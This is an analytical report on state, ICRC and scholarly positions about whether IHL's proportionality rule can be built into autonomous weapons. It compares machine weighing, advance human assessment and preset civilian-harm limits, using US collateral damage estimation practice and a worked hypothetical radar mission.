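# State and ICRC positions on whether proportionality can be programmed into weapons

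## The proportionality rule and three ways of programming it

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a war may fight. Its proportionality rule forbids an attack on a military target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Armed forces already have weapons that find and strike targets by themselves once switched on, and governments have argued for more than ten years about how the user of such a weapon can obey the rule. Some hold that a person must assess each attack in its own circumstances, which they call context-specific human judgement. Others think it is enough for people to limit beforehand what the weapon may strike, where and for how long. Many states have set out detailed positions, as has the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian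 organisation that promotes IHL.

Much of the argument takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. It is open to all parties and to other states and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW works by consensus, so any state party can block a text. From 2024 the GGE's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether a treaty would follow. According to a UN transcript, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September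 2026. In November the CCW's review conference gave the GGE two more years to draft an instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia had opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and that the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework will wait until the drafting ends.

### What the rule requires

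The usual wording of the rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate if it "may be expected" to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that together "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, people who plan or decide upon an attack must not launch it if they expect excessive harm, and an attack already under way must stop if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

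Several states in the autonomous weapons debate are not parties to the protocol. The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Türkiye never signed. The proportionality rule still applies to them because, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, state practice has made it binding in both international and non-international conflicts.

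Harm is incidental when it falls on civilians from an attack aimed at a military target. An attack aimed at the civilians themselves is unlawful whatever it gains. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count as incidental harm. Damage to property and indirect effects that the attacker could reasonably foresee do count, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025. In 2016, the ICRC and Université Laval brought some twenty military, academic and government experts to Quebec to discuss the rule. Gisel's report of that meeting, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, recorded a general view that one civilian life weighs the same as another, and that lives weigh more than property.

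The advantage must be military, which rules out a purely political or economic gain. It must also be "concrete and direct", which the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol takes to mean substantial and relatively close, so an attacker cannot count a benefit that might appear only in the long term. A target's value changes with the situation. The Quebec experts agreed that destroying two identical tanks could justify different levels of civilian loss in different conflicts. The chance of success matters too. In the *Gotovina* case, prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia argued that a target's value should be considered relative to the likelihood of destroying it.

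There is a long-running disagreement about how much of the fighting a single proportionality assessment should cover. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, declared when they ratified the protocol that they would consider the advantage from an attack as a whole. The standard example is the Allied bombing of the Pas de Calais in 1944, where each raid gained little by itself but the main purpose was to make the Germans expect the landing in the wrong place. The ICRC accepts that an assessment of linked strikes may count the advantage of the larger attack, provided that the larger attack is a finite event with defined limits. For a weapon that can strike several times in one mission, this affects how much advantage the user may weigh against the harm from each strike.

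Nobody has defined "excessive", and the law contains no common unit for lives and radars and no permitted ratio between them. An Israeli military manual that Gisel quotes calls the matter "a question of degree" with no set formula. Other manuals give mostly easy examples, such as an air strike on an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the next field, which is proportionate, or the bombardment of a village to get at one sniper, which is not. One expert in Quebec described a harder case, in which a strike will probably kill the leader of the Islamic State group and two junior commanders, along with about 15 civilians, and will damage a nearby school. The expert saw no straight answer. Most of the others did not see this as a problem and thought that the law could work while leaving commanders a margin of appreciation. However, some participants had put identical scenarios to different armed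 forces and received radically different replies. Anyone who wanted to program the comparison into software would therefore have no agreed set of correct answers to test it against.

The law sets a standard of conduct rather than a formula. The words "expected" and "anticipated" tie the assessment to the time before the attack, so a later reviewer must disregard hindsight. In the *Galić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. A strike can therefore be lawful even if it killed many people whom nobody could have known about, and a reckless strike remains unlawful even if the street happened to be empty. Commanders cannot simply plead ignorance, because they must do what is feasible to find out. The 1987 commentary adds that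 the interests of civilians should prevail where there is reason to hesitate.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies after this first assessment, and its wording differs in a way that matters for autonomous weapons. Article 57 imposes the duty to refrain on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase the ICRC cites as a sign that the law requires human assessment. The clause on cancelling names no addressee; an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if the problem "becomes apparent". Several of the Quebec experts took this duty to reach everyone down to the person pulling the trigger. A pilot who arrives to find more civilians than the planners expected has to reassess the attack. But the participants also observed that many pilots never see the target and release bombs towards coordinates programmed earlier, so a gap between the last human look and the explosion already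 exists. An autonomous weapon can make that gap much longer, and the specific target remains undetermined during it.

### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, after activation, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. It strikes when what its sensors pick up matches a target profile, a set of characteristics such as a radar signature, a shape or a direction of travel. The technology can be crude. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until a target appears) and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. It does not count a missile that steers itself to a target that a person has picked. The usual name in Geneva is lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). Under the GGE's draft wording in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*,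 a weapon can be a LAWS even when a human has set the parameters of its targets.

Target profiles make proportionality difficult to judge. Someone who fires a guided missile at a particular radar knows which radar it is and roughly when the missile will arrive, and can find out what is beside it. Someone who activates a weapon against a type of radar knows the type, but the time, place and surroundings of the strike depend on later events, such as which crew switches its radar on, where the vehicle has parked by then, and whether a family has stopped on the same road. Civilian harm depends almost entirely on such details. The user can narrow the possibilities by setting mission parameters before activation, which limit the target type, area, duration and number of strikes. Armed forces already do much of this. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles,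 radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and nearly always with an operator who watches and can intervene. The ICRC also sees a trend towards more kinds of targets and more situations of use.

### An example mission

A hypothetical mission allows the positions to be compared on the same facts. A commander wants to destroy an enemy's mobile air-defence radars and sends out a munition that searches a 10 km by 10 km square for two hours. It may strike only one type of radar, at most four times. Such a radar is a military objective by nature, meaning that it is inherently military, so the commander need not consider whether a civilian object has temporarily become a target because of how it is used. The commander must still consider the risk to people nearby.

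Suppose each strike has a 5% chance of having four civilians in its blast area, all of whom would die. Expected deaths are then 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 per strike and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 for the mission, if the munition uses all four strikes. In the worst case, four civilians are in the blast area of every strike and 16 people die.

The worst case, 16 deaths, is far above the average of 0.8, and its likelihood depends on whether the four risks are independent, which the figures so far do not settle. If they are, the chance that all four come true is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, and there is about an 81% chance that no civilian dies. But the risks may have a common cause, such as out-of-date intelligence that misses displaced families camping beside all the roads the radars use. If either all four strikes kill civilians or none do, the chance of 16 deaths rises to 1 in 20, but a commander who looks only at the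 average would not notice, because it stays at 0.8.

In the variant, a market opens near the radars after activation. One of the strikes now has a 50% chance of killing 20 people, which is 10 expected deaths from that strike alone and fifty times the earlier figure. The radar it targets still matches the profile.

The example has no number for the military advantage because the law has no unit for measuring it. It also leaves out injuries and damaged buildings, which a real assessment would have to include. Using averages is also a simplification. Gisel records a suggestion that the attacker should weigh each value together with its likelihood, which is close to calculating an expected value, but the rule does not prescribe this calculation.

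### Three meanings of "programming"

The claim that proportionality can or cannot be programmed into a weapon may mean three different things, and much of the dispute depends on which one the speaker means. If one delegate denies that a machine can weigh civilian lives against the value of destroying a radar, and another says that the commander may lawfully launch the mission, they have not yet contradicted each other.

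In the most ambitious meaning, machine weighing, the weapon itself compares expected civilian harm with military advantage during the mission. Over the market, it would have to detect the crowd, estimate the deaths, and work out the military value of destroying the radar at that moment. That value might depend on whether three other radars have already been hit, or whether the air raid they threatened has been called off. Finally, the weapon would need a rule for deciding how many deaths are too many for a given advantage. Better sensors could help it detect the crowd, but they would not supply this rule, on which human commanders themselves differ.

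Under advance human assessment, by contrast, the software contains nothing about proportionality. The munition checks the signature, the boundary of the square, the time and the number of strikes left. Before activation, the commander has judged that any strikes within those limits will be proportionate. A commander who doubted this could have shortened the search or excluded a village from the square. The quality of the judgement therefore depends on how well the commander can foresee what will happen in that area over the two hours. A market that opens every Thursday is foreseeable. If this market was not foreseeable, the munition will strike beside it as it would in an empty field, unless someone is watching and can call off the strike.

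With a preset harm threshold, a person decides in advance the maximum civilian harm to accept for a kind of target. The weapon estimates the harm from each strike and does not strike if the estimate is above that maximum. With a limit of one expected death per radar, it would carry out the ordinary strike, estimated at 0.2, but not the strike near the market, estimated at 10. The weapon does not have to assess the radar's military value, because the person who set the limit has already done so. It does have to detect the crowd at the market, because if its sensors miss the crowd, its estimate stays at 0.2 and it strikes.

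Armed forces already use numbers in a similar way. The Quebec experts described software-like routines that estimate collateral damage from the munition, the place and the time, and scoring matrices that rank harm and advantage as low, medium or high. Standing orders in several forces also set a threshold of expected civilian casualties above which an officer must seek higher approval. In recent conflicts this threshold fell from double digits to single digits and sometimes to zero. According to Gisel, many of the experts found such tools very useful for supporting a commander's decision but unfit to replace it. The casualty thresholds are not legal limits, and a senior commander may still approve an attack above the threshold if the target is important enough. A munition that has lost contact with its operators cannot seek that approval, so the threshold would have to serve as an absolute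 limit.

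## Preset limits on civilian harm: the military lawyers' proposal and the replies

The campaign group Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them, partly because it thought no robot could follow the proportionality rule. Two American military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, replied in *Out of the Loop* (2013), arguing that a weapon could comply if people did the hardest part of the assessment in advance. Their proposal is a detailed version of the preset harm threshold, and Schmitt made much the same case alone in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013).

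### How the limit would work

The two lawyers argue that a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may still be lawful against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes, because no civilians are there. Proportionality matters only where civilians or their property may be close to the target. In such places, according to Schmitt, the weapon must assume that any person or object it cannot identify is civilian and include them in its estimate of the harm.

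The estimate would be based on the munition's precision and blast, the method of attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that people are inside them. US forces already calculate civilian harm from inputs like these, and Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that software could do the same.

Schmitt and Thurnher find military advantage much harder to assess because it changes with the situation. A tank firing on friendly troops, for example, is worth more than one far from the front. They thought machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well on their own any time soon, so they would have the commander do it beforehand. The commander would set a maximum number of civilian casualties for a tank, having judged that harm up to that limit generally satisfies the proportionality rule. They suggest that in intense fighting, valuing an enemy tank at one civilian would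 generally be reasonable. If the fighting were so light that a tank did not justify any civilian deaths, the commander would not use a weapon with that limit fixed in it.

Since one number has to cover many situations, Schmitt and Thurnher want the limit to be either very conservative or adjustable. In an article he wrote alone, Schmitt asks for both. Operators could set the limit just before launch, or change it remotely while the weapon is searching. The two lawyers expect that software will later adjust the limit by itself for specified factors. The limit might be higher for a tank in a large formation than for a lone tank, because the formation is a bigger threat, or higher for a tank heading to the front than for one driving away.

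In this last step, the machine does part of the weighing. A weapon that raises its own limit on civilian harm because tanks have massed is estimating military advantage, although crudely and from factors that people chose.

People would still decide whether to launch, what limit to set and whether to change it during the mission, and Schmitt and Thurnher hold them fully responsible for all three. An operator who sends a weapon with an imprecise warhead into a city, where excessive harm is reasonably likely, has broken the proportionality rule whatever the software does afterwards. The duty to take precautions also forbids using an autonomous weapon if one under direct human control would cause less civilian harm without reducing the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk.

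The radar mission shows that the effect of a limit depends heavily on how the commander writes it. The ordinary strikes, at 0.2 expected deaths each, pass a ceiling of one, but a very conservative ceiling of 0.1 would block them all, and the munition would come down without having fired. A ceiling on each strike does not cap the total. Four strikes at 0.9 each would all pass a ceiling of one, although together they carry 3.6 expected deaths, so the commander would need a second limit for the whole mission. A limit on expected deaths also treats a 5% chance of killing 20 people the same as the certain death of one person, since both come to 1.0, though a commander might well see those two strikes differently.

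### The American method for estimating harm

Schmitt and Thurnher build on a practice called collateral damage estimation. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff set it out in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that a later version has replaced. The practice rests on five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many casualties will there be? Finally, would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to take the decision?

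Analysts work through up to five levels. At each level they draw a hazard area around the target, and if no civilian object lies inside it, they record a "low" estimate and stop. The first level uses a single radius, wide enough for nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory. Later levels shrink the radius by restricting how the attack is carried out, for example by requiring a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the target building. These restrictions protect civilians, but they can make the mission less likely to succeed or expose the attacking forces to more danger.

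Only the fifth level produces a number of casualties. Analysts reach it when they cannot clear the hazard area by other means, or when the target has a civilian use as well as a military one. For each building or outdoor area they calculate:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on whether people are indoors and how close they are to the explosion. For example, if a quarter of a 1,500-square-foot building is affected, the affected area is 375 square feet. If the tables list eight people per 1,000 square feet at night and the factor is 0.25, the estimate is 0.375 × 8 × 0.25 = 0.75. The analyst adds up the results for all the buildings and rounds the total up, here to one casualty. Day and night are calculated separately, so an attacker can sometimes lower the estimate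 by waiting a few hours.

A weapon's computer could easily do this arithmetic, but the arithmetic leaves out some of the possible harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that nobody should present the result as a precise casualty count. The method does not cover weapon malfunctions or secondary explosions, and it ignores passers-by, such as drivers and pedestrians, unless analysts can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. In the radar mission, the four people who have a 5% chance of being near each radar do not meet that standard, so the official method might put the expected harm at zero instead of 0.2.

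An autonomous weapon could in principle do better than an analyst, whose estimate may be hours old, because it observes the scene moments before it strikes. But it would have to recognise people, which is much harder than looking up a population table. The zones used for moving targets would transfer more easily. Analysts may draw these around the civilian buildings along an expected route and treat a strike outside them as low risk. A commander could load the same zones into a munition as mission parameters.

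The accuracy of the estimates is uncertain because the Pentagon has rarely checked them against results. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who became military adviser to the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that he had not seen it reconcile estimates with results in more than 20 years of work on the subject. He recalled that targeters used historical census figures for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Pentagon spokesman replied that statistics on a single tool were impractical because too many things affect civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm did differ.

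Expected and actual civilian deaths differed enormously in a US strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017. An aircraft bombed a building to kill two snipers on its second floor. According to the Pentagon, the bomb also set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were in the building, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved the strike if he had known. A preset limit on expected civilian deaths would not have helped, because the estimate would have left out these civilians.

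### Cut-off values and who had to approve

For years, US commanders set numerical limits on the civilian deaths they would accept. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that the practice grew out of an incident on the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set the numbers in advance, so that a commander could immediately show that a strike was within the authorised limit.

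The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2011 it was called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". It varied with the target, as Schmitt and Thurnher's limits would. Gersten said the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. For much of the Obama administration, the value was zero for most targets, until the rules were loosened at the end of 2016.

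Under the 2015 instruction, a command whose estimate exceeded the value had to refer the strike to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the decision. Gersten, later a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State group, said he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a value of 15. Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Gersten saw this as a return to the commander's own judgement of proportionality. His account also suggests that the referral could become a formality, at least between officers who trusted each other.

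The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018. Its spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful. A revised instruction kept the estimation method, however. Critics of the change thought the values had forced commanders to consider civilians. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said such harm fell when the value was low. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected to setting the value at zero because this demanded far more than the law does and, in his view, gave the Islamic State group more time to commit atrocities.

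Deptula's complaint points to the difference between a cut-off value and a legal finding. The value determined who had to approve a strike, and its calculation leaves out military advantage. A strike above the value could therefore be lawful, and one below it could be unlawful. With a value of five, for example, an attack that kills three civilians to destroy an abandoned lorry would not need higher approval, but it would plainly be excessive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the method neither adds to nor reduces anyone's obligations under the law of war. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 likewise describes US policy standards as routinely more protective than the law requires.

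Some journalists and human rights organisations, by contrast, called the cut-off value a war crime. Graham (2018) rejected this in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* because the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires a guilty state of mind. A cut-off value therefore proves neither that a strike was lawful nor that it was criminal.

Schmitt and Thurnher know this distinction and describe the US method as a policy tool. But under that method a commander still had to judge whether a strike below the cut-off was proportionate, whereas under their proposal the weapon strikes once the estimate is below the limit, and nobody reviews that case. The American experience supports their claims that software can help to estimate harm and that officers can put figures on acceptable harm for different kinds of target. It offers little evidence that such a figure can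 replace a commander's judgement of the particular strike.

### Objections to a preset number

Military advantage can change after the commander has set the limit. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that proportionality needs a case-by-case assessment because the value of a target keeps changing with the conflict. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, is more open to the technology and accepts that a machine could in principle comply with IHL. He too considers military advantage the hard part, because it depends on the commander's plans and on what both sides are doing, and the weapon would need constant updates about them.

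Schmitt and Thurnher concede that military advantage depends on context, and they propose changing the limit remotely as circumstances change. This works only while the weapon can receive messages. If the air raid that the radars threatened is called off while the munition is out of contact, it will keep applying a limit based on the radars' earlier value. A short mission reduces this risk, because a commander can often judge what a radar will be worth over the next two hours but could hardly do so for the next three months. At the time, the US military's research agency was designing an anti-submarine vessel to operate by itself for up to 90 days, although a human was to approve any attack, at least initially. The objection is therefore much stronger against long missions than short ones, and it does not rule out preset limits altogether.

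Human Rights Watch objected that the proportionality test "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data", and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes behind human judgement. It cited the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which calls proportionality a question of "common sense and good faith for military commanders". Schmitt and Thurnher quoted the same passage in support of preset limits. They reasoned that if the law leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, the limit for a tank has to be reasonable but not exact.

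The objection is strong against letting a machine do the weighing, but it does not fully answer the proposal for a preset limit, because a human has already made the value judgement and the weapon only compares two numbers. The underlying disagreement between Human Rights Watch and the two lawyers is over whether choosing a number beforehand counts as making the judgement the law requires. *Advancing the Debate* (2014), a later paper by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, described the weapons Human Rights Watch opposed as ones that would select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement". Schmitt and Thurnher would say that the person who sets the limit is meaningfully involved. Their critics would say that this person has only made a general judgement about tanks, not about the particular attack.

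This is the weakest point of the preset limit, because a limit set for a class of targets will be wrong for some members of the class. Suppose the limit for a tank is one civilian. One tank is about to fire on a column of troops, and another has broken down and been abandoned by its crew. Destroying the second may gain so little that even one civilian death would be excessive, but the weapon applies the same limit to both tanks because both match the target profile. Software that adjusts the limit for a tank's direction of travel would catch some of these cases, but it would miss any factor that its programmers had not thought of or that its sensors could not detect.

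The defenders reply that a conservative setting makes the weapon err towards sparing civilians. A lower limit does allow fewer unlawful attacks, and it also blocks more lawful ones. But only a limit of zero completely removes the problem of the worthless tank, and a weapon with that limit holds fire whenever it predicts civilian harm, without weighing lives against military advantage. A low limit also helps little if the weapon's sensors miss people, as they might miss the crowd at the market in the example mission.

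### The comparison with human commanders

Schmitt replies more generally that all these objections demand more of machines than the law demands of people. Soldiers in combat also face unforeseen events and have to decide quickly with poor information. The law expects only reasonable conduct from them, and Schmitt sees no basis for a stricter standard when the same decision is made through software. Commanders also use rules of thumb. The cut-off values of 30 for bin Laden and zero for a minor commander were judgements about classes of people, which officers made before anyone had seen the site of the strike.

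He supports this with two disasters. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 the pilots of two American fighter jets passed close enough to look at two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, but misidentified them and destroyed them.

These cases show that a human in the loop does not guarantee a good decision. They are weaker evidence about proportionality, because both crews had misidentified their targets, so neither was weighing civilian lives against a correctly identified military gain. A fair test would compare a commander who judges each strike with one who sets a limit for a whole class of strikes, giving both the same information about civilian harm. Neither Schmitt's article nor the joint one contains such a test. It would be hard to design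 because different armed forces have answered identical scenarios in radically different ways. Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller have since addressed the wider comparison between autonomous weapons and human soldiers in *Beyond the Ban*, where they divide the debate into "techno-pessimists" and "techno-optimists".

Schmitt and Thurnher add that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. An autonomous weapon might carry better sensors than the available crewed aircraft, or a non-lethal weapon that the aircraft lacks. If the autonomous weapon were banned, an attacker could lawfully use the aircraft and cause more civilian harm, as long as that harm was still proportionate. This is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon. It does not show that a commander should let one attack a list of targets under a preset limit on civilian harm, since an army could use the same sensors and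 still have a person approve each strike.

### Software that advises a commander

In that arrangement, the software supplies the estimate and perhaps a recommendation, and a human decides. The US military has used such tools for years. One of them, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, automates much of the collateral damage estimate, according to Defense Daily. In principle, this avoids the problem of the class limit, because someone can still notice that the tank has broken down.

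Even when a person approves each strike, their orders may set a limit for a whole class of targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that early in the war in Gaza the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative marked by a system called Lavender. The officers said the army had authorised more than 100 for some senior commanders. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its procedures require an individual assessment of advantage and expected harm for each target. If the officers were right, a human approved every strike but applied a limit based on the target's rank, much as Schmitt and Thurnher's weapon would apply a preset limit. The reported limits were also far higher than the one civilian per tank that the two lawyers had offered as reasonable.

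In *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024), the international law scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey warned that software which produces targets faster leaves people less room for the judgement and caution that the law requires. An officer who has a few seconds for each recommendation may be able to do little more than confirm that the estimate of civilian harm is under the limit. The officer could still refuse, so the legal difference between advice and autonomy remains, but the assessment of each case may be no better than one made in advance for an autonomous weapon.

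### How early people may make the judgement

The dispute over preset limits is therefore also about timing. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) mapped it in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They found that IHL provides no general answer on what type and degree of human involvement it requires. States and experts disagree because they have different ideas of what kind of law IHL is.

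On one view, IHL regulates effects, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. A preset limit is then acceptable if it keeps harm within the law, which is a question of evidence about sensors, estimates and error rates. On the other view, IHL also requires people to make certain evaluations and judgements themselves. Better sensors would not settle the matter, because a weapon's user could fail to meet this requirement even if the weapon produced a lawful result every time.

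Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac break the disagreement into questions about who must apply the rules, what they may hand over to a machine, and how far in advance and from how far away they may make the evaluations that the law requires. Timing is the most difficult of these questions for a preset limit. Someone who holds the second view could still accept a limit that a commander sets for one road and one afternoon, but reject the same limit if a programmer wrote it into the weapon years before the war.

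The study also sets three conditions for any use of these weapons. Users must be able to reliably foresee the weapon's effects, keep its operation and effects within the limits of IHL, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. A preset limit helps with tracing responsibility because it leaves a record of the number and who chose it. It helps keep the weapon within IHL only as far as the harm estimate is accurate. To foresee the weapon's effects, the user needs to know how its estimates will perform in the area it will search.

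Governments' positions do not divide cleanly between these two views. The United States and the ICRC both hold that the law binds people. The United States also holds that the weapon itself need not make legal judgements, which could allow preset limits. The ICRC concludes from this that the people bound by the law must be able to assess every strike the weapon may make.

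## The ICRC: humans must assess every strike the weapon may make

The ICRC developed this position over more than ten years and set it out most fully in a paper of October 2025, reissued that December with edits and an executive summary. It does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. It accepts that a commander may judge proportionality before activating a weapon, even one that will later choose among several radars, but only if the limits on the weapon are tight enough for the commander to foresee what each strike could do.

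### From activation to the strike

The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can follow IHL only through the decisions of people. A commander may leave technical tasks to a machine, but a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine performs those tasks well enough for the attack to comply. The ICRC rejects describing weapons as making the "decision" to attack, since a human always decides to launch them. Its earlier paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019, updated 2021) lists proportionality among the judgements that combatants cannot transfer to "a machine, a piece of software or an algorithm".

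Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", so every strike has to obey the rules on attacks. The definition does not specify whether a munition that strikes four times carries out one attack or four, or whether an attack starts when a person activates the weapon or when a target triggers it. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ, but it considers each engagement of a specific target a separate attack that begins at activation. In the radar mission, one launch could therefore begin four attacks, or none if no radar switches on, and the commander would learn the number only afterwards.

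The ICRC's reasons are that humans must make the legal assessment and that, with an autonomous weapon, they can make it only before activation. It also draws an analogy with mines. The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the CCW applies several of the usual rules on attacks when someone lays a mine, rather than when a vehicle drives over it.

The first reason will convince only people who already agree that the assessment must be human. Someone who thinks the law regulates results could reply that the attack begins when the munition dives at a radar, and that the software's performance at that moment is what matters. The mine rules are independent evidence, but states wrote them for one kind of weapon, perhaps because the general law had left the question open.

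If the attack is already under way while the munition searches, the duty to cancel or suspend it applies for the whole two hours, not just the seconds before impact.

During those two hours the user does not know which radar the weapon will hit, or when or where. The ICRC's central demand is therefore that users ensure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with IHL, whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must allow for every relevant change in circumstances that they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small.

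The commander of the radar mission would have to consider every place in the 100 square kilometres where a radar could park, and anything else there that might match a radar's signature. Suppose a village lies in one corner of the search area. If a strike beside the village would be excessive, the commander must exclude the village from the search area or not launch, even though most radars stay well away from it.

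### What the ICRC says nobody can code

The ICRC twice describes limits on reducing legal assessments to numbers, both times when discussing distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. It writes that the definitions of a combatant and a military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". It goes further about people, writing that whether a person is protected from attack depends on assessments that "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" for a target profile.

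Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects a thief who acts for personal gain, but soldiers may attack one who is helping the enemy, while they do so. A sensor would register the same movements in both cases. It might also confuse a soldier who is laying down a rifle to surrender with one who is about to fire it. Some states take a white flag to mean surrender, and others take it to mean a wish to talk.

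In its discussion of proportionality, the ICRC says that the user lacks the necessary facts, because both the harm and the advantage depend on a time and place that nobody knows yet. It rejects letting a machine weigh the harm against the advantage because the law assigns that judgement to people, and it does not argue that a computer could never make the comparison. Better software would therefore not change its answer.

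Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, went further in *Operationalising human control*, an article for the website Grounded Curiosity. Defina counted the ban on disproportionate attacks among the rules that require "qualitative, context-specific judgements" rather than numbers. Defina wrote that these were value judgements and that human input at earlier stages could not replace the user's control at the point of use. That would be a strong objection to a casualty limit that a programmer had fixed years before. The ICRC itself holds that a weapon's technical features, including future ones, do not in themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. On that view, a preset harm threshold could be an extra safeguard, but the commander would still have to make the assessment.

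### Judging harm and advantage in advance

The ICRC sets no distance or time limit on the foreseeable indirect harm that the user must count. For example, if a strike on a radar might also cut power to a hospital, any resulting deaths there over the following days would count.

The military advantage is just as hard to determine. In the radar mission, the first strike might open a corridor for friendly aircraft and the other three might add little, or the corridor might open only when all four radars are destroyed. The commander does not know beforehand how many radars the munition will find, or in which order.

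The result of the comparison also depends on how much of the operation it covers. *Reflections on "Incidental Harm"* (2018), a law article, reports agreement that the right unit is neither a single strike nor a whole military campaign. The ICRC's view that each engagement is an attack seems to conflict with this, but the ICRC lets the user consider the larger operation when judging the advantage. In its example, which closely resembles the radar mission, an armed force launches loitering munitions against enemy radars as part of a complex attack from the air on the air-defence system. The strikes all serve to destroy one composite target, so the commander may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. Without such a connection, the commander must weigh the harm from each strike against the advantage of that strike alone.

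The ICRC cites the Quebec meeting on proportionality for this. Gisel reports that one expert there gave the example of a force seeking air supremacy. The force would gain far more by attacking all the enemy's aircraft, airfields and radars than by attacking some of them, because supremacy opens up many other military options. Some of the experts warned that an attack should be judged by how much it contributes to victory, not by the value of victory itself, which would seem to outweigh any amount of harm.

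To illustrate the warning, suppose that destroying the whole air-defence system would justify at most eight civilian deaths. If the commander credits each of the four strikes with the value of the entire system, the limit is eight deaths per strike and 32 for the mission. If each strike is credited with a quarter of that value, the limit is two per strike and eight in total. In 1999, when states were defining the crimes that the International Criminal Court would try, the ICRC told them to apply "the same scale" to both sides of the comparison, according to Gisel.

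Treating the whole mission as a single attack causes a different problem, because it can hide one very harmful strike among several much less harmful ones. In the market variant, one strike is expected to cause 10 deaths and the other three 0.2 each. That makes 10.6 for the mission, or 2.65 per radar, which a commander might accept. On the ICRC's view, the strike beside the market must be proportionate on its own, with its 10 expected deaths weighed against the military advantage of destroying that one radar. The *Galić* judgment offers some support for this view. The judges examined the shelling of a football tournament as a separate incident and found that an attack on a crowd of about 200 people would clearly be expected to cause excessive harm.

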